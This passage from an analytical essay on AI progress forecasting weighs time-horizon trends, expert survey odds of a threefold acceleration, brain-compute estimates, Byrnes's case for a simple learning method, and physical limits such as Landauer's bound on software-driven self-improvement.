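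The forecast already appears to underestimate how fast time horizons are growing. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the current growth at about 10× a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR reported in November that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. At the current pace, that time horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027, two years earlier than the forecast predicts even without a slowdown.

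This is also hard to reconcile with a strict link between compute and time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had grown at almost the same rate. If that still held, compute would also be growing about 10× a year, but even the fastest-growing companies appear to have increased theirs only 4× or 5× a year. Reinforcement learning may have changed the relationship, or AI labour may now be producing better algorithms, which their model rules out. But the slowdown hasn't begun, so their main prediction is still untested.

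Suppose the rule does hold from today's faster pace. If compute growth halved immediately, time horizons would grow 3.2× a year (the square root of 10), which is about the pace of 2019 to 2025. Month-long tasks would arrive in the summer of 2028 instead of the autumn of 2027. The delay would be less than a year because time horizons are already much closer to a month.

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that post-training was the most likely area for rapid progress.

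The survey defines threefold acceleration as effective compute growing as much within some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If training compute grew 4.5× a year in those six years and algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, effective compute grew about six-million-fold in total. To match that in two years, it would have to grow about 2,500-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency would have to improve roughly 550-fold a year if training compute kept growing 4.5× a year, and about 2,500-fold a year if training compute stopped growing.

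Nothing measured in 2026 is close to this. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of effective compute at about 10× a year. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress on the capabilities index was 1.9 times as fast as before, but that compares one company with its own recent past. Little time is left, since the last two-year period that counts starts in January 2027. If progress began that period at 1.9 times the old pace and sped up steadily, it would have to reach 4.1 times the old pace by the end of 2028 to average three times.

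Even so, the superforecasters' 8% now looks low. They raised it to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, and the trend in time horizons makes that quite plausible in 2027. The experts' estimate for the same scenario rose only from 20% to 20.5%. The experts gave a threefold acceleration better than even odds only if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The gap between the groups deserves little weight because the sample is tiny and some participants may have understood the definition differently.

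## Arguments from the brain and from physical limits

Forecasts based on past trends can't include methods that nobody has found yet. The human brain is evidence that such methods exist. It can do scientific research on about 20 watts, whereas one of the newest AI chips uses about 2,500 watts of a data centre's power. Many people conclude that far better software must be possible for existing machines. Others conclude the opposite from physics, which sets a minimum on the energy computing takes.

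### The computing in a human lifetime

The brain's power use of about 20 watts is a misleading basis for comparison because it combines two separate advantages. Brain cells may use less energy per operation than chips, and the brain may need fewer operations to learn the same thing. A company with a fixed stock of chips can copy only the second advantage, so the number of operations matters more here than the power use.

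Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer. The method he trusts most counts the signals passing through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

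Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on the central estimate a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for Grok 4, used about 500 times as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP, or a thousand lifetimes. Kaplan gave a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred lifetimes, for most of 2026's Claude models. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that ceiling includes reinforcement learning.

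The answer changes enormously across Carlsmith's range. The last column uses the earlier example of 100,000 chips running at 30% of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

| Brain's computing (FLOP per second) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | Grok 4's training run, in lifetimes | Time for 100,000 chips to do one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 | 9 hours |
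| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 | 39 days |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 | 1,000 years |

In the first three rows, existing machines can do more than enough arithmetic for human-level learning. By NVIDIA's figures, a single Rubin chip does 16-bit arithmetic at four times the rate in the central estimate for a brain. In the last row, even the largest AI models have used far less computing than a child, and comparison with the brain is no reason to expect large reductions in computing.

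Carlsmith calls his figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and says neuroscience has no consensus on the question. He also warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers. On the other hand, he was estimating how much computing is enough, and the minimum might be much lower.

The comparison also somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because part of a language model's extra compute goes toward learning far more facts, languages and programming tools than any person does.

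### What evolution contributed

A newborn's brain already has structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10²⁴ FLOP figure leaves out that evolution. If much of what people know were inborn, a computer would have to repeat some of the process, and nobody can estimate well how much computation that would take.

The size of the genome limits how much can be inborn. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper puts the limit at about 10⁹ bits, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses. That is too little to store the strength of each connection, so evolution must have supplied mostly a learning method and some basic drives, with the rest learned from experience.

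But a short description can take a long time to find. On the central estimate, 100,000 chips could train about 950 candidate learning methods a year, each for a full human lifetime. That is a lot of experiments for a company, but very few compared with evolution's billions of trials. Researchers would have to rely on small tests and good judgement about what to try, so experiments may also be a bottleneck for brain-like methods.

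### Memory, wiring and data

Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication keep up with the arithmetic, and he notes that in practice they often don't. One researcher who simulated a brain didn't have enough memory to store its synapses and had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes, about the memory of five Rubin racks. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compared brains and computers by how fast they pass messages around a network. On that measure, the brain was about one to thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer of the time.

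Memory requirements matter a great deal for whether a home computer could match a person, but much less for an AI company. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and AI hardware, thinks they would raise the number of chips needed to train a human-level AI from one to about 1,000. The largest developers have hundreds of thousands.

A brain-like method might also run badly on existing chips. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that AI chips reach their peak speed only when they multiply large blocks of numbers with few zeros, whereas most of the brain's synapses are inactive at any moment. A chip that updated each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses a thousand times a second would do 1,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as there are signals. This inefficiency could cancel the method's whole advantage. The method would then lose out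 because it doesn't suit the available chips, as in Hooker's hardware lottery.

People also learn from little data, and Davidson's case for rapid software progress relies partly on this, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's self-driving cars needed (though the teenager has already spent years learning to see and move). Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, replies that better learning can't make up for data that doesn't exist. Much of what skilled researchers and chip engineers know has never been written down, and some of the missing data would have to come from studies that nobody has run. If Reed is right, progress on existing machines could stall for lack of data, which more chips wouldn't fix.

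### Byrnes's case for a method that needs little hardware

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes much further than Carlsmith. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. Human brains evolved little after the split from chimpanzees, yet humans used them to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which those brains evolved for. Byrnes guesses that an AI built on this principle would need about one gaming graphics card, even to train it from scratch. Going from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research.

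In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes takes the low end of Carlsmith's figures, at most 10¹⁴ signals a second with one FLOP for each, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about the speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090. He thinks even this is too high, because a computer doesn't need to imitate nerve cells to use their method. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Byrnes would cut the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, but admits that he gives no justification for that number.

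His claim about training depends on that hundredfold saving. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the card would need more than thirty years to get through thirty years of learning without the saving, and about four months with it.

Byrnes argues that the brain stores much less information than its synapses could hold. He first put the total at 10 gigabytes or less, which fits on the card. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which doesn't fit. He still gives a 75% chance that one such gaming PC could run a human-level AI a few years after people learn how to build that kind of AI.

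If Byrnes is right, hardware is hardly a constraint, because the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run about 200 million human-level AIs. As Byrnes says, such a jump wouldn't need recursive self-improvement, since a single discovery would be enough.

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in profitable fields, but gives examples such as wheels on suitcases. He also compared the missing method to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not solved despite a $1 million prize. A proof found with AI settled that problem in November 2026, which counts somewhat against his view that language models will be no more than a helpful tool in the search for the new method.

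The cortex shows that a better way of learning exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the method is simple or will be found soon. Byrnes notes that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict each other and that none has produced more than toy simulations. He says the most likely way he could be wrong is that researchers may miss an important principle and make up for it with brute force, in which case a human-level AI could need thousands of times as much hardware as he expects.

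### How much room is left for better software

Davidson and Houlden use the lifetime figure to estimate how far AI software could improve before reaching its limits. They start from an AI that can do all AI research and assume that training it took 10²⁸ FLOP. A human lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the AI's training is 10,000 times less efficient. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widen this to a range of 100 to 1 million times.

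Human learning isn't perfect either, so they add the improvements that might be possible beyond it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Training for longer relative to the size of the brain | 10× to 100,000× |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Much better teaching material | 3× to 300× |
| Escaping physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3× to 100× |
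| Combining the best of human variation | 3× to 10× |
| A better learning method than evolution found | 3× to 30× |
| Direct sharing of knowledge between copies | 3× to 10× |

The low figures multiply to about four factors of ten and the high ones to about fourteen. Davidson and Houlden find fourteen implausibly high and suspect that some of the gains overlap, so they cut the high figure to ten. Adding the first gap gives 6 to 16 factors of ten, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

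Only the first row rests on a calculation, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the others are guesses. The calculation applies the Chinchilla rule to a brain with 10¹⁴ connections that takes in one piece of data per second. It implies that a smaller brain with far more experience could learn as much with about 30,000 times less computing. But DeepMind derived that rule from transformers, and nobody knows whether it holds for brains. The 10²⁸ FLOP figure is also an assumption. If an AI that could do all AI research took only 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the room for improvement would shrink by a factor of ten.

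Gains of this size would also far exceed any on record. The 700-fold gain in matching GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude.

The distance to the limit matters because, in the median case in their simulations, progress stops accelerating a sixth of the way there. That is after one year's worth of progress if the limit is 6 years' worth away, and after about 2.7 years' worth if it is 16.

Others see much less room for improvement. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* argues that brains are already reasonably efficient and that intelligence needs predictable amounts of computing. In the comments, one reader expects software to improve by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before further gains need slow and expensive changes to hardware. For a company with a fixed supply of chips, even a hundredfold improvement would be equivalent to having a hundred times as many, but a limit there would end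 an intelligence explosion early.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit is tiny, and both chips and brains use vastly more energy per operation:

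| | Operations per joule | Energy per operation, compared with erasing one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin chip, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 220 million times |
| Rubin chip, 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 25 million times |
| Brain at 10¹³ FLOP per second | 5 × 10¹¹ | 700 million times |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 7 million times |
| Brain at 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 70,000 times |

On the central estimate, the brain performs about 30 times as many operations per joule as a Rubin chip does in 16-bit arithmetic. On the lowest estimate, the chip already performs more operations per joule than the brain, so the brain's advantage comes entirely from its method.

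The comparison with a single bit exaggerates the chip's distance from the limit, since one 16-bit operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the chip still uses about 200,000 times the minimum energy. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study that found the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers improving about 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, reaching the minimum would take about 42 years. Ordinary transistors will probably stop improving well before then because of practical problems such as leaking current and the energy needed to move data.

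Carlsmith uses Landauer's limit to set an upper bound on how much computation the brain does. The brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If each FLOP's worth of work erases at least one bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most that many FLOPs a second, and probably far fewer. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive. Byrnes points out that much of the brain's energy goes to carrying signals, which erases no bits.

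The limit caps how many bits a machine can erase with a given amount of energy, but it has little bearing on how much software can accomplish with those operations. Sorting a million names by repeatedly swapping neighbours can take 500 billion comparisons, while a standard modern method needs about 20 million on the same chip, or one 25,000th as many.

### Whether heat and slower chip progress rule out self-improvement

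Arifette and Dabert, students on a course at the École Normale Supérieure, argue in *Why Recursive Self-Improvement Might Not Be the Existential Risk We Fear* that runaway self-improvement assumes almost unlimited computing power and energy, and that physical limits stand in its way. Moore's law has slowed, smaller transistors are harder to cool, and Landauer's limit restricts how much computing the available energy can support. They expect progress to flatten out as software outgrows the hardware.

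Nothing can improve forever on finite hardware, and Davidson and Houlden include a limit in their model for that reason. But such a limit rules out self-improvement only if current systems are already close to it. On the central estimate for the brain, existing machines can supply hundreds of times the computation that a lifetime of human learning takes. Most models of a software explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, so the case for one doesn't assume unlimited computing power.

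Chip progress has slowed less than the state of Moore's law suggests. Heffernan cites a study that found the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubling every 1.4 years, thanks to specialised circuits as well as smaller transistors. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, hardware became 12 times as energy-efficient in ten years, and shorter number formats brought a further factor of 8. The gains from shorter formats can't continue for long, because some models are already trained in 4 bits instead of 16. No number can have less than one bit, so shorter formats can save at most another factor of four.

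Slower chip progress would therefore weaken the feedback loops that run through better hardware and leave developers more dependent on software. Heat and power limit how many AIs a given site can run. On the central estimate, 100 megawatts would power five million brains, while a site of that size with 40,000 Rubin chips does enough 16-bit arithmetic to match about 160,000 brains. That could still provide a research staff far larger than any AI company has, if somebody finds software that uses the chips as effectively as the brain uses its cells.
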